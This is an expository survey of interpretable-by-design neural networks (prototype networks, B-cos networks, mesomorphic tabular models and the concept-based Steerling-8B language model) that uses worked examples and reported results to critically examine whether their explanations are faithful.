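Hoffmann and colleagues tried a remedy for each problem. Training on images with crafted noise cut the success rate of the first attack to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Compressing random images during training worked better. Accuracy was between 74.6% and 77.7% on both sets of test images, and the scores became more stable, though not completely stable. However, this remedy only helps with differences that a developer anticipates. They present their results as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

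### Birds classified with car prototypes

To test how much the prototype images matter, Baniecki and Biecek took ProtoViT models trained to classify birds, replaced every prototype with the most similar patch they could find in photographs of cars, and fine-tuned the models.

| Transformer inside ProtoViT | Accuracy with bird prototypes | Accuracy with car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |
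| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |

The two larger models still classified birds with about 85% accuracy while displaying car parts as the reasons for their predictions. In one explanation, a bird's eye matched a headlight with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4.

The worked example shows how this is possible. Suppose a headlight has the representation (1.1, 2.8). Its squared distance from the bird's head at (1, 3) is 0.05, the same as for the sparrow-head prototype, so replacing that prototype with the headlight leaves the similarity at 3.04 and the logit at 4.14. Even poor substitutes may work if there are enough of them, because similarities to 2,000 fixed points give a lot of information about where a patch lies in the network's space, whatever those points depict, and the final weights can adapt to them. In a cruder version of the test, Baniecki and Biecek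 assigned the car photographs to bird species at random before projection, and accuracy was still between 68.6% and 77.1%.

The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that prototypes are meaningful. It doesn't show that ordinary prototypes are arbitrary, because normal projection uses only patches from the right species and so wouldn't produce car prototypes by accident. Baniecki and Biecek also warn of visual confirmation bias, the tendency to see the resemblance one expects. When every prototype shows a bird, a user will usually find some likeness between the patches, whether or not the network uses it.

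PIP-Net has no projection stage, so this substitution isn't possible. It is meant to abstain when an image resembles none of its prototypes, but Baniecki and Biecek couldn't reproduce this. Their PIP-Nets for skin lesions and bone X-rays treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained. Baniecki and Biecek also found that an attacker can tamper with a prototype network in ways that don't show up in its explanations.

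They conclude that people should treat prototypes as a way to visualize a network, and should trust these networks no more than other black boxes. For secure applications, they prefer concept bottleneck models, whose labeled concepts prevent this kind of substitution but not concept leakage.

### Whether the highlighted region matters

A heat map might also mark the wrong place, because in a deep network the numbers for one patch depend on a much larger area of the image, and in a transformer they can depend on all of it. Jain and Wallace's LSTM had the same problem with text, since the hidden state for one word also depended on other words.

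Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much this matters for transformers. They made each model process each highlighted region without the rest of the image. They then retrained the models' last layers under this restriction, since a network may do badly simply because it wasn't trained under such conditions. In a separate test, they painted over a region with the image's average color and measured how much of the region's score remained. The table gives results on CUB, including results for their own design, IsoPartFormer.

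| | ProtoPNet | ProtoViT | IsoPartFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the whole image available | 82.9% | 82.5% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy with isolated regions | 42.6% | 0.7% | – |
| Accuracy after retraining with isolated regions | 54.3% | 15.4% | 91.9% |
| Evidence left after painting over the region | 83.7% | 82.5% | 5.9% |
| Correlation between a region's contribution and the effect of removing it | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

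Guessing among 200 species would give 0.5% accuracy, so ProtoViT's isolated regions were almost useless for classification. Their small size may be part of the reason. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave ProtoViT the larger regions that their own model uses, its accuracy reached 44.8%, still far below 82.5%.

The results of the painting test are harder to dismiss. If ProtoPNet credits a wing with part of its prediction, most of that credit typically remains after the wing is removed, so it must come from elsewhere in the photograph. However, Tomczyk and colleagues ran ProtoPNet on a transformer, and the original version might do better. They also compared older designs with their own, IsoPartFormer, which uses a much larger network, although a smaller version still reached 90.7%.

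IsoPartFormer fixes the problem by dividing the bird into six parts and processing each one alone. It compares each part with a prototype for that part and class. It also compares pairs of parts with pair prototypes, because some evidence appears only when two parts are considered together. The class's logit is the exact sum of the terms from these comparisons. Processing the parts separately lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars.

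Tomczyk and colleagues also replaced one part of an object with the same part from another class. On the fine-grained datasets, the term for that part pointed to the new class in 57% to 80% of cases and to the original class in at most 0.5%. A user can therefore be confident about which pixels a contribution came from. But IsoPartFormer measures similarity in its own space, so the user can't be sure which property of those pixels produced the match. If its training images had the compression pattern from Hoffmann and colleagues' test, every isolated part would carry compression traces too.

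### Medical imaging and the five levels of evaluation

Prototypes suit medicine because doctors already compare new scans with earlier cases. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 486 medical imaging studies that use prototypes, up to November 2026, and analyzed 101 of them in detail. They warn that prototypes can represent shortcuts, such as text markers on X-rays or colored patches stuck to the skin, instead of signs of disease.

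Several methods address this problem. In a mammography model called IAIA-BL, experts mark the healthy areas of training images, and the training penalizes prototypes that respond to those areas. Proto-BagNet limits how much of the image each patch representation can depend on. PIP-Net lets a person look through the prototypes and set the weight of any shortcut to zero. Being able to remove shortcuts this way is perhaps the best practical argument for prototype networks, because an ordinary classifier has no list of parts to inspect. However, people can only remove shortcuts they can see, such as a colored patch, and would probably miss compression traces.

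Le and colleagues propose testing prototype explanations at five levels:

| Level | What it links | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prototypes and prediction, in models that also use other information | How much does the prediction change with the prototypes turned off? |
| 2 | Region and prototype | Does the prototype's score fall when the highlighted region is removed? |
| 3 | Prototype and prediction | Does the prediction change when the prototype is removed? |
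| 4 | Prototype and clinical concept | Do experts find the prototype medically meaningful? |
| 5 | Explanation and clinician | Do clinicians decide better with the explanation than with the prediction alone? |

A prototype can pass one level and fail another. The sparrow-head prototype passes level 3 because deleting it changes the label. It would fail level 2 if its score stayed high after someone painted over the bird's head, as the scores of the transformer version of ProtoPNet mostly did.

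Of the 101 studies, 26 show users image parts or whole training cases as explanations, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful. One tests at level 2, by replacing the pixels that the heat map marked as unimportant and checking the prototype's score. The other three test at level 3, by removing the most important parts of a scan, keeping only the patches most similar to the prototypes, or adding artifacts and turning prototypes off. No study covers both levels, so none has followed an explanation all the way from the highlighted region to the prediction. Only one study, in which clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, reaches level 5. Most of the others show a few hand-picked images, check whether heat maps overlap with lesions that experts marked, or score the prototypes themselves.

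Le and colleagues chose the classification and segmentation studies in this group partly for their novelty, so these counts describe new designs better than routine use. Still, only four of the 26 studies with explanations report results on data from a source that wasn't used in training. A network that has learned to recognize one hospital's image processing could pass every test on that hospital's scans and display convincing matches, then fail on scans from another hospital.

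## B-cos networks and the single matrix that summarises them

In a prototype network, the logit is an exact sum of prototype scores, but each score is computed from a patch whose feature values may depend on the whole image. In a B-cos network, each logit is an exact sum of contributions from the pixels. For any one image, all the layers together are equivalent to a single matrix, and multiplying that matrix by the image gives the logits. Attention rollout also produces a single matrix, but that matrix is only approximate.

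### The B-cos unit

An ordinary unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The result, w · x, equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed this unit in two ways. They scaled the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiplied the response by a power of the cosine:

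output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The developer chooses B. With B = 1 the unit is linear, and a higher B shrinks the output whenever the input and the weights point in different directions. For an input of length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, the output is 0.8 with B = 1, 0.64 with B = 2 and 0.57 with B = 2.5. The output never exceeds the length of the input, and equals it only when the directions coincide.

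For example, a unit with B = 2 might have the weight (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. The input (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, where the two terms are the features' contributions.

### From layers to one matrix

The power of the cosine can be moved onto the weights. For one particular input, a B-cos unit then acts like a linear unit with the weights

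w(x) = |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) × ŵ

A layer of such units is a matrix with one row per unit. Suppose the example's layer has a second unit with the weight (0, 1). Its cosine with the input is 0.8, so its row is (0, 0.8) and its output is 0.64. The layer's matrix W₁ has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0.8), and the layer outputs (1, 0.64).

An output unit with the weight (0.6, 0.8) receives these two numbers. Their cosine with its weight is 0.937, which makes its row W₂ = (0.562, 0.749) and the logit 1.04. Multiplying the two matrices gives the same logit directly from the input:

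W(x) = W₂W₁ = (0.337, 1.049)

logit = 0.337 × 0.6 + 1.049 × 0.8 = 0.20 + 0.84 = 1.04

A network with L layers works the same way:

W(x) = W_L × … × W₂ × W₁

logits = W(x) x

Each row of W(x) corresponds to one class. Multiplying each entry in the row by the matching pixel value gives the class's contribution map, whose values sum to the class's logit. A developer can also multiply the layers' matrices only up to an earlier layer to explain an activation there. *FaCT* (2025) uses B-cos contributions in this way to show which parts of an image activate a concept found by a sparse autoencoder.

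The sum is exact only if each layer just multiplies its input by a matrix, so B-cos networks have no bias terms in their layers. Normalization layers also need their learned biases removed. Attention needs less change because, once a transformer has computed its attention weights, it uses them only to take a weighted sum of its inputs.

### Contributions and the effect of removing a feature

If the first feature in the example is set to zero, the input becomes (0, 0.8). The first unit's weighted sum falls to 0.64 and the cosine falls from 1 to 0.8, so the output is 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.512. The output drops by 0.488, although the feature contributed only 0.36.

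| | Contribution | Drop in output when the feature is set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| First unit, feature 1 | 0.36 | 0.488 |
| First unit, feature 2 | 0.64 | 0.784 |
| Second unit, feature 1 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Second unit, feature 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The first unit's contributions sum to its output of 1, while the drops sum to 1.272. In the second unit, feature 1 contributes nothing, yet removing it raises the output from 0.64 to 0.80, because it was pulling the input away from the direction of the weights. Background clutter in a photograph could likewise lower a bird's score while showing a contribution of zero.

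The two columns differ because the altered input has its own matrix. Contributions divide up the network's output for one input and do not predict its output for another. *SIC* (2025), a paper on similarity-based image classification, argues that B-cos explanations are faithful by explicitly treating W(x) as fixed for the image in question, while acknowledging that it varies between images.

A doctor can therefore use the map to see how much of a score came from a shadow on an X-ray, but has to run the network again to find out what the score would be without the shadow. In the lender's logistic classifier, an input's contribution to the score is also the amount the score would change if that input were removed, because the weights never change.

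### Why the matrix of a ReLU network is harder to read

Exactness is easy to achieve. The row (0, 1.25) also gives 1 when multiplied by the input (0.6, 0.8), but it credits the entire output to feature 2. For almost any function and input, many rows give the exact output, so a decomposition needs more justification than the fact that its terms sum to the output.

ReLU networks have a matrix of this kind too, and it comes from their own layers. Because ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, each unit is either on or off for a given image, and each layer acts as its weight matrix with the rows of the "off" units set to zero. Multiplying the layers gives

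logits = W(x) x + b(x)

where b(x) collects the effects of the biases. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele accept that such a matrix summarizes the network accurately, apart from the biases. Their objection is that people can't make sense of it and that it does poorly on quantitative tests of explanations.

"B-cos Networks: Alignment is All We Need for Interpretability" attributes the advantage of B-cos networks to what it calls alignment pressure. An ordinary unit can raise its output by making its weight vector longer, but a B-cos unit has a weight vector of fixed length and can raise its output only by turning that vector towards the input. Training favours a high logit for the correct class, which is highest when every layer's weights are aligned with its input. The rows of W(x) should therefore come to resemble the patterns that identify each class.

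Böhle and colleagues showed this effect in a small experiment. They trained single units on two tasks, each of which was to separate the same cluster of points from a different set of other points. With B = 1, the best weights for the two tasks were very different, because a linear classifier's weights depend on what it has to tell apart. With a high B, both units' weights pointed towards the shared cluster.

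In full networks, more alignment lowered accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.8% with B = 1.25 to 93.2% with B = 2 and 92.4% with B = 2.5, while the contribution maps became better at locating the right object.

The ReLU matrix has the advantage of also being the network's gradient, so it correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change to the input. The B-cos matrix doesn't, because the cosine changes along with the input. Raising feature 1 from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the output of the example's second unit from 0.64 to 0.60, even though that feature's entry in the matrix is zero.

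### Accuracy and localization on photographs

In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) converted many standard image networks into B-cos networks and trained them on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They evaluated the maps with the grid pointing game, which combines nine photographs of different classes into a 3×3 grid and measures what share of a class's positive contributions falls on that class's photograph. A map that spread its contributions evenly would score 11%, or 25% on the 2×2 grids they used for transformers.

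The table compares the B-cos maps with integrated gradients, a post-hoc method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. "ViT" stands for vision transformer.

| Network | B-cos accuracy | Change from ordinary version | Localization, B-cos map | Localization, integrated gradients on ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 90.2% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 79.5% | −1.4 | 86.2% | 27.6% |
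| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 77.5% | −5.0 | 69.6% | 23.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | 60.0% | −10.3 | 69.8% | 39.8% |
| ViT-Base with four convolutional layers in front | 77.1% | +0.3 | 86.5% | 42.0% |

The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the network. Small transformers lost the most accuracy, and large ones lost almost none. For the convolutional networks with standard training, much of the loss seems to come from removing the biases, since ordinary networks without biases mostly did no better than the B-cos versions. In the 2022 experiments, training and prediction also took up to 60% longer than for ordinary networks of the same size.

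Part of the gain in localization comes from the B-cos network itself, and the rest comes from using the network's own map as the explanation. Integrated gradients scored 57.5% on the B-cos ResNet-50, about twice its score on the ordinary ResNet-50, but it is a fairly weak baseline on this test. Grad-CAM also did well, though its maps are much coarser and it explains only part of the network. Attention rollout scored 25%, no better than spreading attribution evenly over the image, because it gives the same map for every class.

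The pointing game is limited evidence. Böhle and colleagues built the grids from photographs that the networks classified correctly and with the most confidence. A map can also place its contributions on the right photograph but exaggerate one part of the object relative to another.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) object more generally in *FunnyBirds* that networks may behave unexpectedly on image grids and blanked-out pixels because their training data included no such images. They generated 50,500 pictures of cartoon birds with five removable parts, such as the beak and the tail, and included birds with missing parts in the training set. A tester can then compare a map's total for the beak with the fall in the logit when the same bird is shown without its beak.

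This test measures the effect of removing parts, so an exact decomposition doesn't guarantee a perfect score. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which real networks generally don't do. The B-cos unit with drops of 0.488 and 0.784 doesn't do so either, although its larger contribution does go with the larger drop.

### Faithful maps that are hard to use

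Some B-cos networks learned a substitute for the bias terms they lack. Böhle and colleagues noticed that the maps of a B-cos ResNet-18 highlighted the border of every image. The border is always present, so the network could use it to add a positive amount to every class's logit. It then apparently used the object to lower the logits of the wrong classes. The maps were accurate, but a bright border would have told a user little about why the network predicted a particular animal. Changing the training targets so that wrong classes should get a logit of zero, instead of a very negative one, moved the contributions back to the object.

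B-cos transformers are an exception because their pixel contributions alone don't sum exactly to the logit. These models add a learned list of numbers to each patch to encode its position, and those numbers also contribute to the logit. Böhle and colleagues report that this didn't harm the maps in practice, but they leave designing a model without these additions to future work.

The published pictures also leave out the matrix's evidence against a class. The program that draws them converts the class's row of W(x) to colors only at pixels whose total contribution is positive. The pictures often look strikingly like the object, which makes them plausible, but a user who needs the evidence on both sides needs the signed contribution map.

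In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) identified another problem: standard B-cos maps of chest X-rays were covered in grid patterns. Many image networks shrink the image between layers by keeping only every second position, which makes fine detail show up as a false regular pattern, an effect called aliasing. The pattern is present in W(x), so the map reproduces it faithfully. Arya and colleagues removed the grids by blurring or filtering the activations before each reduction in size.

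On a pneumonia dataset in which boxes mark the affected areas, a large B-cos network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary version (79.4% against 81.0%) but detected more of the pneumonia cases (about 80% against 45%). The filtered versions kept these results.

Arya and colleagues consider the cleaned maps suitable for clinical use, but the localization results are less encouraging. The boxes cover 11.65% of the image, and only 20% to 22% of the positive evidence in the filtered networks fell inside them. In the smaller of the two networks tested, filtering lowered this share from 24% to about 20%. The overlap between the map and the boxes roughly doubled in that network, but only to about 10%.

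### Language models and graph networks

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) converted BERT and two similar language models into text classifiers with B = 1.5. The conversion kept the pretrained weights and removed the biases, and each model was then trained on its task. Accuracy fell by about 1 point on news topics (AG News) and hate speech (HateXplain) but by 4.2 points on film reviews (IMDB), from 94.1% to 89.9%. Further pretraining on unlabeled text after the conversion raised the IMDB accuracy to 91.8%.

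To test the explanations, they masked the words with the largest contributions and measured how far the predicted probability fell. The table gives this fall in percentage points, averaged over cutoffs from the top 10% to the top 90% of words.

| Explanation | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contributions | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |
| Best post-hoc method, same B-cos model | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
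| Best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| Attention weights, ordinary BERT | 24.4 | 26.8 | 27.6 |

The exact sum does not guarantee this result, because it comes from a removal test. The second row is the fairest comparison, because a converted model may react more strongly to masked words. Wang and colleagues also joined texts of different classes and checked whether each class's contributions fell on its own text. B-cos contributions did best on two datasets, but on film reviews a Shapley-based method applied to ordinary BERT scored slightly higher, at 71.3% against 70.3%.

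Computing B-cos explanations for 100 film reviews took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.76 seconds for the fastest post-hoc method tested. Five students with a background in computing or linguistics rated the B-cos explanations easier to understand than those of three post-hoc methods and agreed with them more, which is evidence that the B-cos explanations are plausible.

A high B can make a text classifier over-predict hate speech when a text contains certain words. In the test set, 49% of the examples containing the word "black" were labelled as hate speech. Ordinary BERT predicted that label for 53% of them, the B-cos model with B = 1.5 for 57%, and the one with B = 2.5 for 74%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to stronger alignment pressure, which makes a model rely on fewer words. The model's explanations may help someone spot the problem, but they don't correct its predictions.

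*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) applied the idea to graph networks, which classify objects made of connected nodes, such as molecules made of atoms. At each layer, the network updates an atom's numbers using those of its neighbors. If it adds the neighbors' numbers and uses B-cos units for the update, the logit is again an exact sum of one contribution per atom.

The conversion lowered the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.72 on compounds screened against lung cancer and from 0.79 to 0.73 on compounds screened against HIV. On graphs made from handwritten digits, it raised the score from 0.86 to 0.93. For three datasets, Groß and colleagues knew which nodes determined the label. They measured the overlap between those nodes and the ones with the largest contributions:

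| Dataset | B-cos | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic graphs | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Molecules with two halogen atoms | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.91 | 0.63 |

An explanation took about a millisecond, compared with 61 to 78 milliseconds for integrated gradients. Groß and colleagues point out that these scores measure plausibility, because they compare the explanation with a known answer instead of with the network's computation. They consider the explanations faithful by construction. That is right for how the logit is divided, but the construction doesn't show what would happen if a halogen atom were replaced, which a chemist might want to know. In graphs whose bonds have their own features, part of the logit can also come from the bonds, which are assigned no contributions. Groß and colleagues also warn that good explanations can create a false sense of security and that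 interpretable models may be easier to reverse engineer.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people connected to the original design. Wang, Groß and many of their coauthors work in Saarbrücken, where Böhle and Schiele developed B-cos networks. Schiele also co-wrote the X-ray paper.

### Networks that generate a linear classifier for each input

A more direct way to get an input-dependent linear model is to train a network to output one. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, presented at a conference in 2024, use a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs are the weights of another model. It reads a record with M columns and generates a weight for each column and a bias:

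logit = w₁(x) x₁ + … + w_M(x) x_M + w₀(x)

"Mesomorphic" is a chemistry term for matter in an intermediate state, such as liquid crystals, and here it refers to a model that is both deep and linear. Unlike the rows of a B-cos matrix, the generated weights are not pushed to resemble the input. Training does penalize large weights, which encourages the hypernetwork to use few columns. The bias also varies from record to record, so a large part of the logit could in principle come from a term that isn't tied to any column.

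Suppose the lender uses such a model, and it generates the weights 2 and −1 and the bias 0.5 for applicant A, whose input is (1, 2). A's logit is 0.5, and the missed payments contribute −2 to it. With the weights held fixed, A's logit without missed payments would be 2.5. But the hypernetwork would generate the weights again for the input (1, 0), and they might be 1 and −1 with the same bias. The logit would then be 1.5, so telling A that the missed payments had lowered the logit by 2 would overstate the benefit of a clean record.

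Kadra and colleagues changed their account of this point. In an earlier version of the work, *Breaking the Paradox of Explainable Deep Learning* (2023), they equated a feature's contribution with the change in the model's output when the feature is removed. The 2024 version sets the feature to zero but keeps the weights generated for the original record, and under that condition the contribution does match the change in output.

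On 35 classification datasets, the mesomorphic network's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the same network used as an ordinary classifier, or from that of CatBoost, a leading tree-based method. It was significantly more accurate than TabNet. On a dataset of credit applicants, it returned predictions with explanations in 0.01 seconds, while SHAP took 17.7 seconds to explain a comparable black-box model.

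Kadra and colleagues also compared the contributions with Shapley values, which measure the average effect of adding a feature. On synthetic data, the correlation was 0.999 for a linear rule, 0.875 for a piecewise rule and 0.741 for a nonlinear one. TabNet's correlations were much lower, from 0.07 to 0.13. This fits the lender's example, because a nonlinear rule makes the weights change from record to record. It is therefore safest to read contributions as effects when the data are linear, but a logistic classifier would be enough for such data.

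## Steerling-8B, a language model that reports concept contributions

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the San Francisco startup Guide Labs, divides a logit among concepts, such as a topic or a tone of writing, whereas B-cos networks divide it among parts of the input. According to Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts a person can understand, and to its training data. Only the explanation based on concepts uses numbers that the model adds up to compute its output.

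### A classifier over the vocabulary

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Steerling-8B has 100,281 of them. For each position in a text, a stack of transformer layers produces a list of numbers h, and the output head multiplies h by a row of weights W_y to get the logit of token y. Generating a paragraph takes many of these classifications.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model. It starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in, whereas most language models write from left to right. In the benchmark tests, it computed logits for every masked position, filled the one with the most confident prediction, and repeated this until the block was full.

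Madsen and colleagues put a concept layer between the last transformer layer and the output head. It gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1 and multiplies that by the concept's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The layer splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum for 33,732 named concepts, u is the sum for 101,196 concepts that the model discovers during training, and ε is the residual, meaning whatever the concepts leave over. The output head is linear, so the logit splits in the same way:

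logit of y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts are active for any token.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the text is "The judge returned to the" and the next token is masked. The list h is (2.5, 1), and the output head's weights are (1, 1) for "court" and (1, −1) for "game".

| Part of h | Value | Contribution to "court" | Contribution to "game" |
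|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal proceedings" (named) | 0.9 × (2, 1) = (1.8, 0.9) | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| "Tennis" (named) | 0.1 × (1, −1) = (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0.2 |
| A discovered concept | 0.3 × (0, 2) = (0, 0.6) | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Residual | (0.6, −0.4) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | (2.5, 1) | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The model picks "court", mostly because of "legal proceedings". The largest contribution to "game" comes from the residual.

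The three parts always add up to h, so the finished model gives the same logits as it would if h went straight to the output head. The contributions would therefore add up exactly to the logit even if the concepts were useless. If "legal proceedings" had an activation of 0, for example, the residual would grow to (2.4, 0.5) and contribute 2.9 to "court", and the logit would still be 3.5. Anyone who switches a concept off by hand has to keep the residual at its old value, because recomputing it would cancel the change.

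Training encourages the model to use the concepts in its predictions. It randomly drops the residual, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, so the model can't rely on it. For much of training, the output head also often receives the correct named concepts instead of the model's predicted ones, which discourages concept leakage.

The contributions explain only the last step, from h to the logit. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain the 32 transformer layers that compute h. A user learns that "legal proceedings" added 2.7 to the logit, but not how the model detected the topic.

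### A library of 33,732 concepts

Training a model this way requires text labeled with concepts. Madsen and colleagues found no existing library that was broad enough, so they built one with a system called Atlas. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and used Mistral Small 3.1, an open-weight language model, to tag each one. They then grouped the roughly 14 million different tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" were in the same cluster. They discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, used the same model to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list consists mostly of topics, plus about 80 tones, 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups and 8 categories related to AI alignment.

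A smaller network then learned to assign these labels and annotated about 11 billion passages of training text. Its labels cover whole passages, typically of 150 to 256 tokens, and don't mark which words express the concept. Steerling-8B therefore trains on the probability that a concept appears at least once:

passage score = 1 − (1 − k₁) × (1 − k₂) × …

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's activations at the masked tokens of the passage. Activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 give a score of about 0.92. One confident token is enough, so the model has to work out for itself where in a passage a concept belongs.

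On passages outside its training data, the annotator's labels averaged 2.94 out of 5 for relevance, where 3 means "moderately present". Mistral Small, which had also written the tags and the names, produced these scores. In checks of the earlier stages on 50 passages each, people gave somewhat higher scores than Mistral Small did.

People also tested the names. For 100 concepts, Madsen and colleagues listed the words that occur unusually often in passages with that label. Nine annotators saw only these lists and tried to name each concept. They found a recognizable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27%, and noise in 17%. In a second round, eight annotators rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from:

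| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighboring concept in the library's subject tree | 2.08 |

The names are therefore at least as good as names that people write from the same evidence. But this study tested the library, which existed before the model, so it can't show whether the variable called "legal proceedings" inside Steerling-8B responds to legal proceedings.

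### Input words and training passages

Users of Steerling-8B can also see which input words mattered and which training passages resemble the answer. Both come from calculations run alongside or after the prediction.

Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients to calculate the contributions of input words. This is the post-hoc method that served as a baseline for B-cos networks, and it needs a starting point that represents a missing word. In most language models, any choice is artificial, but Steerling-8B was trained on masked words throughout, so the mask token is a natural choice. However, the calculation also uses blends of the mask token and the actual word, and the model was never trained on those. Masking the word and measuring the change in the logit would avoid these blends.

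To retrieve training passages for an answer, a small network converts the model's internal numbers for that answer into the format of a separate search model, which looks for the nearest matches in an index of about 11 billion passages. When Madsen and colleagues searched for 1,000 passages from the index, the right one appeared in the top ten 96.8% of the time. This measures how well the search engine works, but doesn't test the link between an answer and its sources. They state that the results show similarity and not influence, which is weaker than the announcement's promise to trace tokens to training data.

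### The cost of the concept layer

Madsen and colleagues argue that interpretability adds "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". To test this, they trained left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer, in sizes from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters. At each of four compute budgets, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss (error in predicting unseen text). They then fitted a power law in which the lowest loss is proportional to compute raised to a negative exponent.

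| Model type | Exponent without concepts | Exponent with concepts | Fall in loss when compute doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 | 4.1% without, 4.7% with |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 3.6% without, 4.9% with |

Madsen and colleagues don't believe that the models with concepts improve faster and would eventually overtake the others, although the results, taken literally, imply this. They explain that the improvement looks steeper because the small models waste much of their capacity on the concept layer. This layer has the same number of concepts in every model, so it makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

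The results are evidence against a penalty that grows with scale, at least among small models. They don't establish that the penalty is fixed, because the effect of a change in an exponent grows as compute increases. For left-to-right models, adding concepts raised the exponent relating the best model size to compute from 0.528 to 0.621. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the best size would grow about 38-fold without concepts and 73-fold with them.

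The range of the comparison is also narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract. The budgets ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for ordinary models and from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ for models with concepts, a factor of about 50 from lowest to highest. Steerling-8B extends the range to 7.6 × 10²² operations, but Madsen and colleagues report no ordinary model of that size trained on the same data. They used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and its actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was fairly good, but it doesn't show how much better the model would have been without concepts.

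The benchmark comparison is less controlled. The table gives average scores on seven tests for the base models and on six tests for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
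| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models, from 2023 to early 2025, used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling-8B. The base version of Steerling-8B scored about 11% below their average, close to the 10% that Madsen and colleagues report. The instruction-following version scored 26% below, which is harder to call competitive. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, was well ahead in both columns.

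Some of the gap comes from training mistakes unrelated to concepts. Madsen and colleagues found that they had masked too much text late in training, which lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about a quarter from its peak. They had also included too little mathematics and code. Training on another 150 billion tokens fixed much of this, raising the MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4% and the score on a test of school mathematics from 14.0% to 44.4%. We can't use the benchmark scores to separate the effect of the concept layer from the effects of compute, data and training mistakes.

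All of these measurements come from Guide Labs, which has a stake in the result and has built a platform on the model, presented in *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026). Outsiders can run Steerling-8B themselves, as an engineer did on a desktop machine for Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*. Repeating the comparison with ordinary models would be harder, because Guide Labs did not release the training code.

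### What passes through the residual

To measure how much of a prediction comes from concepts, Madsen and colleagues compute

concept share = (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y|) / (|k · W_y| + |u · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

In the invented example, this gives 3.3 / 3.5 = 0.94 for "court" and 1.7 / 2.7 = 0.63 for "game". The average for Steerling-8B was 0.876, or 0.893 after instruction training. The value predicted from the trend in the small models was 0.915.

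The 88% share includes discovered concepts, which are three times as numerous as named ones, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction the named concepts explain. It also leaves out the signs of the contributions. If the named concepts contributed 5, the discovered ones −4 and the residual 1, the concept share would be 0.9, but the logit would be 2 and the residual would supply half of it. A user needs the three signed totals for a token to judge how far to trust the named concepts.

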